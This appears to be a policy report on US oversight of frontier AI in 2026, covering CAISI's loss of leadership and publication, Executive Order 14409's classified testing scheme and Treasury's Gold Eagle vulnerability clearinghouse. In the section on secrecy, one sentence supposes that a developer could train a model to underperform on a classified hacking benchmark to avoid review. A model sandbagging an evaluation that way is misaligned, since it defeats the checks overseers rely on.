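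### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. He left after four days because the White House asked him to resign, although the centre belonged to Commerce. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters (TechNews, *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026). Fall had been in the job for only three months, and nobody had given a reason for his departure (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026).

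The head of NIST then became CAISI's acting director and still held both posts in November. This keeps the chain of command short, but the head of NIST already has a large measurement laboratory to run. CAISI has had no full-time director to argue for it while other offices were deciding what it should do. The vacancy could also make developers hesitate to share unreleased models, because they rely on personal trust as well as a signed agreement.

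### The halt to public reports

Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models into effect, according to unnamed "people familiar with the matter" cited in a Wall Street Journal article by Amrith Ramkumar. The article is the main account of the halt, and Hindustan Times reprinted it as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It appeared the week after Trump signed the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the whole administration was working closely together and Cairncross was doing excellent work, but her quoted comments do not address the halt.

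The same unnamed people described a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in evaluating models, and the order was a win for both. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. The order left NIST with only a consulting role, and these officials thought it had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, which GAO would call duplication.

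The halt followed an earlier restriction in May, when White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Journal's sources. Transformer confirmed that a section on those agreements had disappeared from the department's website and said Commerce gave no explanation. Both outlets reported that CAISI went on testing models internally, and neither said that the agreements themselves had ended.

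OpenAI sided with CAISI. Its June policy blueprint called for giving the centre more money and more responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing. OpenAI knows the centre's work well, but it also has an interest in the outcome, because a developer would sensibly prefer testing by a centre that cannot delay a release over testing by security officials who might find a way to do so.

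The case for a pause is reasonable. The NSA and its partners were about to set a classified threshold for hacking ability, and a detailed public report on the same ability could help outsiders work out where the threshold lay and help criminals choose a model. But neither concern applies to results on censorship or political bias. Companies that use these models and researchers who study them also lose a source of results that neither the developers nor their competitors produced.

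The halt had at least one apparent exception. In August NIST's website listed a joint evaluation by the British institute and CAISI, probably the one of Kimi K3. Officials may have found a joint report with a foreign government harder to hold back, or they may have been content to publish bad news about a Chinese model. CAISI also continued to issue guidance, including the practices for AI incidents that it published with the NSA and CISA in October. The halt seems to have applied mainly to findings about particular models.

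The centre's halt in publishing research also lasted longer than its stated purpose would suggest. By early August the White House had met its deadline for the voluntary testing framework that the June order required, according to Axios reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Three months later the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

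### Questions from Congress

In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had no permanent head and why it had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). His complaint about publication was narrower than the halt the Journal had described. The 2025 DeepSeek report had included a test for party narratives, and Khanna said such results were no longer appearing. The complaint was awkward for the administration because its own Action Plan had asked for public evaluations of Chinese models.

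Ten days earlier, five Senate Democrats had asked the administration to explain how it decided to limit access to advanced models. They called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Both letters arose because outsiders could see neither the government's test results nor the rules it applied to them, although the senators did not ask specifically about CAISI's reports. MeriTalk noted that the administration had not said publicly what the new framework contained or when companies would start using it.

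Commerce has a poor record of answering such questions. On 16 October Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years". She set a deadline of 6 November, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covers all her requests to the department, so it does not prove that Commerce refused to discuss CAISI specifically.

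The department could ignore Lofgren with few consequences because the minority party on a House committee cannot issue subpoenas on its own. Democrats won the House in the November elections and will become the majority in January 2027. Lofgren is poised to lead the committee, with AI among her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

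### The move towards the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' summary, carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official. The White House and Commerce could not immediately be reached for comment.

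A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been in about April, the month the White House removed Burns. If the account is right, Cairncross would have been giving instructions during the June halt to a unit that Lutnick had asked him to help run. The officials who resented his influence may not have known about the invitation or may not have accepted it.

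The two officials' accounts are compatible, but each favours the speaker's own side. The White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer. The Commerce official said the department had offered to share control long before anyone took its staff.

Four weeks later, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former government officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two knew about the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, the interagency task force on AI, and had commissioned a report on the technology's risks.

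It is fairly likely that control was shifting, because the October and November reports both suggest it and rely on different people. Neither report establishes that the three officials had moved.

### How others can direct a unit that keeps its mandate

None of this required an executive order. NIST still employs the centre's staff, and Lutnick's 2025 list still describes their purpose. The White House offices have no statutory power to run a Commerce laboratory, but the president can instruct the secretary, who can instruct NIST. A secretary who has invited two White House officials to co-manage a unit is also unlikely to refuse their requests.

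The table sets out the main ways to control a unit like this one and what reportedly happened to each in 2026.

| Means of control | Who formally holds it | What happened in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of director | Commerce | White House removed Burns after four days | Several press reports; unnamed officials on the motive |
| Publicity about agreements | Commerce and NIST | Announcement taken down in May | Removal visible on the website; unnamed people on who ordered it |
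| Publication of findings | Commerce and NIST | White House officials told CAISI to stop in June | Unnamed people, in the Wall Street Journal |
| Management | Commerce secretary | Lutnick invited two White House officials to share it | One unnamed Commerce official, in The Information |
| Placing of senior staff | Commerce and NIST | Plan to move three to the White House | One unnamed White House official, in The Information |
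| Daily reporting | Head of NIST, as acting director | Staff asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, in the Associated Press |
| Appropriation | Congress | Stayed at $10 million | Public record |

An informal reporting line can matter more than a formal one. The formal line determines who signs an employee's appraisal and approves the budget, but the informal line can determine who sees a draft first, which model the evaluators test next and whether a worrying result goes any further. The informal line also leaves outsiders little to examine, because a request that staff brief someone else each week may never be written down. An executive order, by contrast, appears in the Federal Register, where a senator can read it and write to the officials it names.

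Moving the three officials would be a bigger step, though it might not require changing CAISI's mandate. Federal agencies can lend each other employees through an arrangement called a detail, and the employee normally keeps the original post. The centre could therefore keep its name, its agreements and its place on NIST's website while its most senior people worked elsewhere. This would be awkward for developers, who signed their agreements with Commerce and might no longer know which office decides what to do with the results.

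Congress controls the appropriation, the only item in the table that the White House cannot change by talking to Lutnick. Congress could forbid the centre from spending CAISI's money on staff working elsewhere, or require it to publish its findings. Without such conditions, the administration can use the money for any lawful work it gives the staff.

### Lost independence or a place in the room

Critics of the move fear that political officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such a role. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that through its appointments to the Super Intelligence Force, the administration presented model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at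 the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The halt to public reports supports this view, since White House officials reportedly ordered it. But CAISI's independence was already limited. The Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of Commerce, yet no statute protects its director or its findings, and the Commerce secretary used its DeepSeek report to praise American industry. The centre had some practical distance from the White House, but its habit of publishing was probably more valuable, because it let outsiders check the centre's claims.

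The argument for the move is that CAISI had been too far from the decisions. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the models could do, and his office appears to have tested one of them days earlier. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among people with access to the president. An evaluator who works for Kratsios and Cairncross might at least be present when decisions are made. Britain offers some support for this argument. The chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer says the institute has more influence than CAISI because of its close links to government.

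Britain's example supports placing evaluators close to political leaders but not keeping their work secret, because the British institute still publishes findings under its own name. The American plan could work the same way if CAISI's evaluators advised the White House and also resumed publishing reports. A greater risk is that their new superiors would listen to them on questions that suit those superiors, and that the evaluators would lose the means to tell anyone else when they were ignored.

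Supporters also hope a more prominent centre would attract more money. Kratsios has already said it needs more, and a White House office can press for a larger request in the president's budget. Congress would still have to agree, and the incoming House majority may be reluctant because its letters to the Commerce Department go unanswered.

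## The June 2026 order on testing frontier models

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put three bodies other than CAISI in charge of a new scheme for testing frontier models. Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark for the hacking ability of AI models and design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, and the NSA director alone decides which models count as covered frontier models.

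The White House's published text of the order also includes an unusual requirement that the three agencies consult the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, "through the National Cyber Director". The director, Sean Cairncross, therefore takes part on her behalf, which probably gives him more influence than his own small office would.

### How the order came about

The administration had shown little interest in AI safety rules until April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also announced a model that can hack, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A law firm writing on Mondaq credits the two announcements with reshaping the administration's policy.

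At the end of that month Cairncross's office met with technology and security companies and, separately, with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials were then considering having the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release, and White House staff briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported this on 5 May, the day Commerce announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Commerce was therefore expanding one testing programme while the White House was planning another.

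By late May the White House had a draft order and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it, but he abruptly cancelled the signing. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had served as Trump's AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

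Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had not expected the cancellation and were unhappy about it, according to Mint. A White House team had spent months negotiating the order and had consulted a range of industry executives. Mint's unnamed sources said Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. That detail is second-hand, but it fits Lennett's account of the lobbying.

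The order that Trump signed on 2 June was nearly the same document. The main change cut the maximum time for which developers could give the government access to a model from 90 days to 30. Mondaq's law firm calls this a compromise between the security and anti-regulation camps. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the forum LessWrong, thought the concession was very small and the order was a significant loss for Sacks's side.

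The change was probably bigger than that for developers, who release competing models within months of each other and could have lost much of a lead in 90 days. It affects the security agencies less if they only want to run a benchmark than if they also want time to repair the flaws a model finds.

Treasury's prominence seems to come from Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to Mint's sources. A law firm writing on Mondaq reads Treasury's control of the order's clearinghouse for software flaws as a sign that finance will have a key role. The evidence that Treasury also leads the testing is weaker. Section 3 lists it before War and Homeland Security, but that order follows cabinet rank.

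### One model's route through the scheme

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model called Heron. It plans to release Heron to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

The company first has to work out whom to contact. The order says developers can "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a model under development is covered, but it names no agency. The NSA is a sensible guess because its director makes the decision. The company might instead call Cairncross's office, which ran the spring meetings, or CAISI, which it may already know. The threshold is classified, so the company also has to decide whether to call without knowing what it is.

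Treasury, the NSA and CISA must "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, but the order doesn't specify which of them then runs it on a particular model such as Heron. The NSA is again the most likely, given its staff and classified networks. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the company has no guarantee of seeing Heron's score. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that companies will learn how their own models performed, but warns that developers without security clearances may not.

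The order also leaves a gap in how it protects the company's secrets. It requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property when the government gets access to a covered frontier model. Heron is not yet a covered model, and the agencies can hardly find out whether it should be without using it. The order does not require the same safeguards for that test, though the agencies could choose to apply them.

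The NSA director then decides whether Heron is a covered frontier model. This is the only step for which the order names a single responsible official. The bodies he must consult about the label do not include NIST or Treasury, although Treasury helps build the benchmark.

The order sets no deadline for his decision, requires no written reasons and provides no appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should get a written explanation, redacted only where national security requires it, and a right to appeal to another authority. She regards these as the minimum that companies get in other regulated fields, including export control.

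The label doesn't require the company to do anything. If the company chooses to continue, it gives the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order again refers only to "the Federal Government", so it doesn't specify which agency holds the model or which others may use it.

Under this wording, the access period comes before Heron's release to partners on 1 March, so it could begin on 30 January. News reports often describe the period as the 30 days before a public release, which would mean that access to Heron began on 2 March.

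The period is tied to the date the company has planned, and the order gives the agencies no power to extend it. But the order doesn't specify whether the initial test counts toward the 30 days, or what happens if the testers find something alarming on day 29. De Mooy wants a rule that the developer may release the model when the period ends, unless the government identifies a legal power to restrict it and explains why. The order is already close to that on paper, because section 3 disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement.

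The company and "the Federal Government" also choose together which trusted partners get Heron early. The order names no agency to make this choice and gives no criteria. Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals get access to covered models where appropriate. That gives CISA a good claim to a role in choosing partners, but section 3 does not assign it the choice. Before the order, developers had mostly chosen partners themselves. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

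After that, the company can publish Heron. If the company later retrains Heron and the model gets better at hacking, section 3 does not require another test. De Mooy points out that fairly cheap methods such as fine-tuning can change a model's abilities after the main training run.

### The same company's agreement with CAISI

If the company is one of the five with CAISI agreements, Heron may already be in another government testing programme. The table compares the two programmes.

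| Step | Responsible under the June order | Under a CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | No agency named | CAISI |
| Testing | Treasury, NSA and CISA build the benchmark; no agency named to run it on a given model | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies if they join |
| Designation | NSA director | None |
| Access before release | "The Federal Government", for up to 30 days | CAISI |
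| Choice of trusted partners | The developer with "the Federal Government" | Not among CAISI's tasks |
| Risks tested | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons |

The order doesn't require the NSA to use CAISI's results or share its own. Three days after the order, Trump also rescinded the 2024 memorandum, which had required agencies to send the Institute their test results within 30 days. So the company may have to prepare the same model for two sets of hacking tests, with neither group of testers learning what the other found. This would meet GAO's definition of duplication. The agencies could agree to avoid it, since the order lets them coordinate with others "as appropriate".

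The agencies cooperate on some things. According to ExecutiveGov, their joint October guidance on AI incidents drew on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models. But sharing results from a classified benchmark is harder than writing guidance together.

The White House had a simpler option, which the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier suggested in May. Developers would agree to give CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, supported the idea because it needed no legislation or new legal authority. It would also have given developers a single contact. But CAISI's $10 million budget would have been a serious problem, and the centre lacks the NSA's knowledge of how foreign governments attack computers.

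Some lawyers expected CAISI to keep a larger role than the text gives it. An article in the National Law Review describes the order as apparently setting up a voluntary framework "through NIST oversight", but later notes that NIST only has to be consulted, although it has traditionally handled AI benchmarks.

### What the White House built

The agencies finished on time. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* quoted a White House official as the source for the scheme being final, and White House staff met with companies the next day to go through it. The order required the agencies to design the scheme "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The agencies may have asked for the companies' views earlier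 without showing them a draft.

The White House does not plan to publish the document, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The public therefore knows its contents only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Several news outlets agree on the main points, which makes the accounts more credible, but the outlets may share some sources.

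The scheme reportedly covers a model if its developer keeps the weights private, its abilities are state of the art and it poses a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the document does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says developers and the White House might disagree about which models qualify. It also says the scheme would probably cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

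This definition differs from the order's, which depends only on a model's hacking ability, not on how its developer distributes it. If the reports are right, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, could pass the threshold and still fall outside the scheme.

The exemption covers both US and foreign open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy would focus on top-tier products from American developers, and note that open models do not yet match them. The document also reportedly includes a clause stating that it does not restrict open models after their release. But CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that AI experts put open models only months behind the best closed ones, and that the exemption applies "at least for now". According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials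 told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the scheme to open models.

The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds alone. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model, because a company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it after launch. The better argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme has little influence over the Chinese companies that make the most popular open models, so delaying only their American competitors might push users towards the Chinese ones. Nvidia, a large American developer of open models, sent staff to the August meetings, and its chief executive had met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before. It is not known whether he influenced the exemption.

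During the 30 days, the scheme reportedly limits which employees can use the model and requires high-security storage and a detailed log of everyone who opens it. Various officials, rather than a single office or agency, take part in the review, so the company behind Heron might still not know whom to call. Some people in the industry told Mitchell they had received little guidance on how the process would work. Others replied that the document would change with the technology.

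Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results less likely to be out of date by launch. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw a few days before launch has little time to fix it.

It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. The answer could matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it would come after the American agencies in the order's sequence. The British government did not answer Axios's questions about the scheme, and the European Union declined to comment. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking whether the scheme stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

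### GPT-5.6 and Astra

Before the scheme existed, the government was already helping to decide who could use a new model. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). De Mooy says that the restriction lasted two weeks and that the government approved roughly 100 organisations. The government has never published how it chose them.

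A place on that list is valuable. A bank with early access can look for flaws in its own software before criminals get the same tool, and a software company can start building products before its competitors do. De Mooy calls this "industrial policy without accountability". She expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lose out because they lack the standing to negotiate a place.

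OpenAI has given one of the few public signs that a developer has used the August scheme. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". He also spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The American institute would be CAISI, but his remark does not establish which agency tested Astra or whether the NSA director designated it.

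Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review under the scheme, or even disclose that it took place. Developers normally describe their safety tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. But if a card mentions no American agency, readers can't tell whether none tested the model or the developer left the review out. Outsiders could also check CAISI's reports on particular models before the White House reportedly halted them.

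### How voluntary the scheme is

The order invokes no statute that could make the scheme compulsory, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without such a statute. So the company behind Heron can lawfully ignore the scheme.

Several critics nonetheless call it a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this case in June, citing the limits on GPT-5.6 and the loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable model after an export-control order from Commerce. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in August. Mondaq's law firm advised developers that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because refusing might damage their reputation and bring national security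 scrutiny.

The critics are probably right about the pressure. A company that has watched Commerce restrict a competitor's product has good reason to cooperate with the NSA, despite the disclaimer in section 3. But both of the foundation's examples came before the scheme existed, so they show that the government could restrict a model without it. The scheme might help developers by replacing improvised demands with a fixed 30-day period, but only if the administration keeps to that limit, which outsiders can't easily check.

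Others thought the order was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". His complaint is also partly justified, because a developer willing to accept the government's displeasure can release a dangerous model without showing it to anyone.

### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on science policy, criticised the NSA director's authority both to set the threshold and to decide which models cross it. Nobody outside the agency checks either decision, so an error could go unnoticed. If the benchmark overstated Heron's hacking ability, the company would go through an unnecessary review. If it missed an important skill, the government would fail to examine a model it had meant to review.

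The strength of this objection depends on the meaning of the disputed phrase "such a determination". IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reads the order as having the three agencies set the threshold and the NSA director then decide which models meet it. On that reading, Treasury and CISA help set the standard, so the NSA has less control than the federation claims. The difference may be small in practice, because neither Treasury nor CISA has the NSA's experience of breaking into computers, and they would find it hard to dispute its judgement about what counts as dangerous.

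As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors to work between the developers and the agencies that decide. The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates are a national security centre at the non-profit MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have already worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure buildings and technical staff.

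The proposal copies the government's approval process for cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines the product and a federal agency makes the final decision. The centres have an advantage over commercial testing firms because their contracts restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

These centres are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark, but it might be reluctant to tell its main customer that the threshold was in the wrong place. A centre that answered to another department would be a better check on the NSA, though it would take longer to set up.

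The federation accepts that an assessor would require time and money. Examining every model would be difficult to schedule, because the government has each model for at most 30 days. An assessor could instead examine the benchmark at any time without delaying a release, which might catch most of the serious errors.

It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would be easier to adopt than the outside assessors. The criteria would not reveal anything about the benchmark, and a water company that failed to get early access could at least find out why. Publishing them would also give NIST a definite task in a scheme that currently only requires others to consult it.

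### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, acknowledges that an adversary who saw the tests could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them to avoid the label.

A columnist at Semafor defends broader secrecy. In his view, nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, and the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does. He thinks the scheme's practical use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep that private anyway. If he is right, critics who compare the scheme to drug approval have misunderstood its purpose. But the scheme would also be harder to present as a safety measure, because an agency that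 wants to use a model's hacking skills has some reason not to disclose the flaws the model finds.

The administration's defenders also told Mitchell that the document is still changing. That is a weak reason to withhold it, since agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them.

Most critics accept that the test is classified but object to keeping everything else secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The order itself classifies the benchmarking process but does not say that the access scheme should be secret. White House staff also discussed the scheme with company employees, many of whom probably have no security clearance, which suggests that much of the document is not classified.

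Export control offers a precedent for publishing part of it. For decades the government has published simple technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, and kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes a similar public screen for AI, so that a developer could predict before a training run ends whether its model would face review. The screen could use the amount of training computation, as the 2023 order did. She warns that this measure is crude, because developers can stay just under a limit or improve a model cheaply afterwards. She would therefore use it only to decide which models need the classified tests.

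On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the scheme's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, though they accepted that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argue that a document only the largest companies have seen puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the largest companies' models. They also want Congress to see the scheme while it considers its own AI legislation. The signatories range from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader.

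The point about small developers applies more strongly to those with closed models, because the scheme reportedly exempts open ones. A small company whose closed model might be state of the art has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it has never seen.

Two groups have tried to get the document under the Freedom of Information Act. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request in August and argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration in early September to enforce its own request, which also covers the legal authority behind the scheme. The act lets agencies withhold properly classified information, so the benchmark will almost certainly stay secret. The access rules are harder to withhold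 on that ground, unless the administration has classified them too.

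## Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Knowing that a model is good at hacking helps little unless someone also fixes the flaws it can exploit. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form a clearinghouse for this work. CISA had already been doing much of it for years, and the clearinghouse, which opened in July, relies heavily on CISA's systems.

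According to the White House's published text of the order, the clearinghouse must coordinate scanning so that agencies and companies don't all search the same code. It must also find flaws and confirm that they are real, then rank the repairs and help distribute patches. Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives Treasury no power to make them fix anything.

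### Why the number of flaws became a problem

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 security release, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the normal monthly load. Microsoft credits the increase to bug hunting with large language models. It is good that defenders found these flaws, but administrators still have to test and install all the patches.

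Most of the flaws will never hurt anyone. Microsoft had passed 4,000 for the year by October, while only 26 Microsoft flaws had joined CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who was then running vulnerability management at CISA, said that month that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". It is hard to know which ones, because a flaw that looks harmless when first reported may not stay harmless. Gazlay also said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run code remotely.

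AI models also produce reports of flaws that don't exist. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) found that this is a much bigger problem for open-source projects than for companies like Microsoft. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, who can spend an evening disproving a report that a model wrote in a few minutes.

Defenders have little time to sort through the reports. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, within minutes of learning about the flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived seven days after exploits on average.

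### Who was already doing the work

CISA had the broadest role before the order. In a process called coordinated disclosure, its staff receive reports of new flaws, contact the companies or volunteers responsible for the software and help them agree on a date to publish the details. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a federal statute that lets the agency receive information about vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure. The programme covers medical devices and industrial equipment as well as ordinary software, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

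CISA gets some outside help with this. A team at Idaho National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, supports CISA's disclosure work, according to a May presentation by the team's leader (Bean, 2026, *Insights into the CVD Process*). Since 2020, CISA has also relied on VINCE, a reporting platform built by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

Separately, CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which included the 26 Microsoft flaws. Federal civilian agencies must fix every flaw in it by a set deadline. On 26 October, for example, CISA added two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and gave agencies three days to fix them (MeriTalk, *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP*, 2026). For private companies, the catalogue is only a guide.

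CISA also funds the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people can be sure they mean the same one. NIST then adds severity scores and lists of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database. Both programmes had trouble before the current surge. NIST fell far behind on its entries in 2024, and the contract to run CVE nearly expired in April 2025.

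The NSA shares threat information with companies that hold defence contracts and looks for weaknesses in their internet-facing systems. It also works with CISA on public advice. In July 2026 the two agencies and their Japanese and Dutch counterparts published guidance on how an organisation can set up its own disclosure programme (NSA (2026)).

Treasury's experience is mainly with banks. It is the agency responsible for helping the financial sector protect itself, but it shares even that responsibility with the bank regulators. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that leaders from four of these regulators described their own cyber defences to the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December. The four were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National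 Credit Union Administration.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much more work these programmes can take on, because most are small parts of larger budgets. CISA's budget of roughly $3 billion in 2025 also paid for network defence, election security and much else. The agency lost about a third of its staff that year. Section 2(c) of the order added to its duties by giving it 30 days to issue new directives and help small infrastructure operators get security tools.

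### What opened in July

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. This was 12 days after the deadline, but officials said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking reports, so Treasury may have formed it on time. In the announcement, the White House said Gold Eagle used the government's "existing authorities and resources", and gave no budget or number of staff.

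Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that Treasury would manage it, with contributions from the other agencies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes.

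In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a "software capability" that takes in AI-assisted reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that pass this stage open cases in VINCE, CISA's own platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Gold Eagle therefore looks more like a screening step for CISA's disclosure programme than a new institution at Treasury. White House officials had told reporters in July that VINCE was new, although CISA had been using it for six years. They may have meant an upcoming upgrade.

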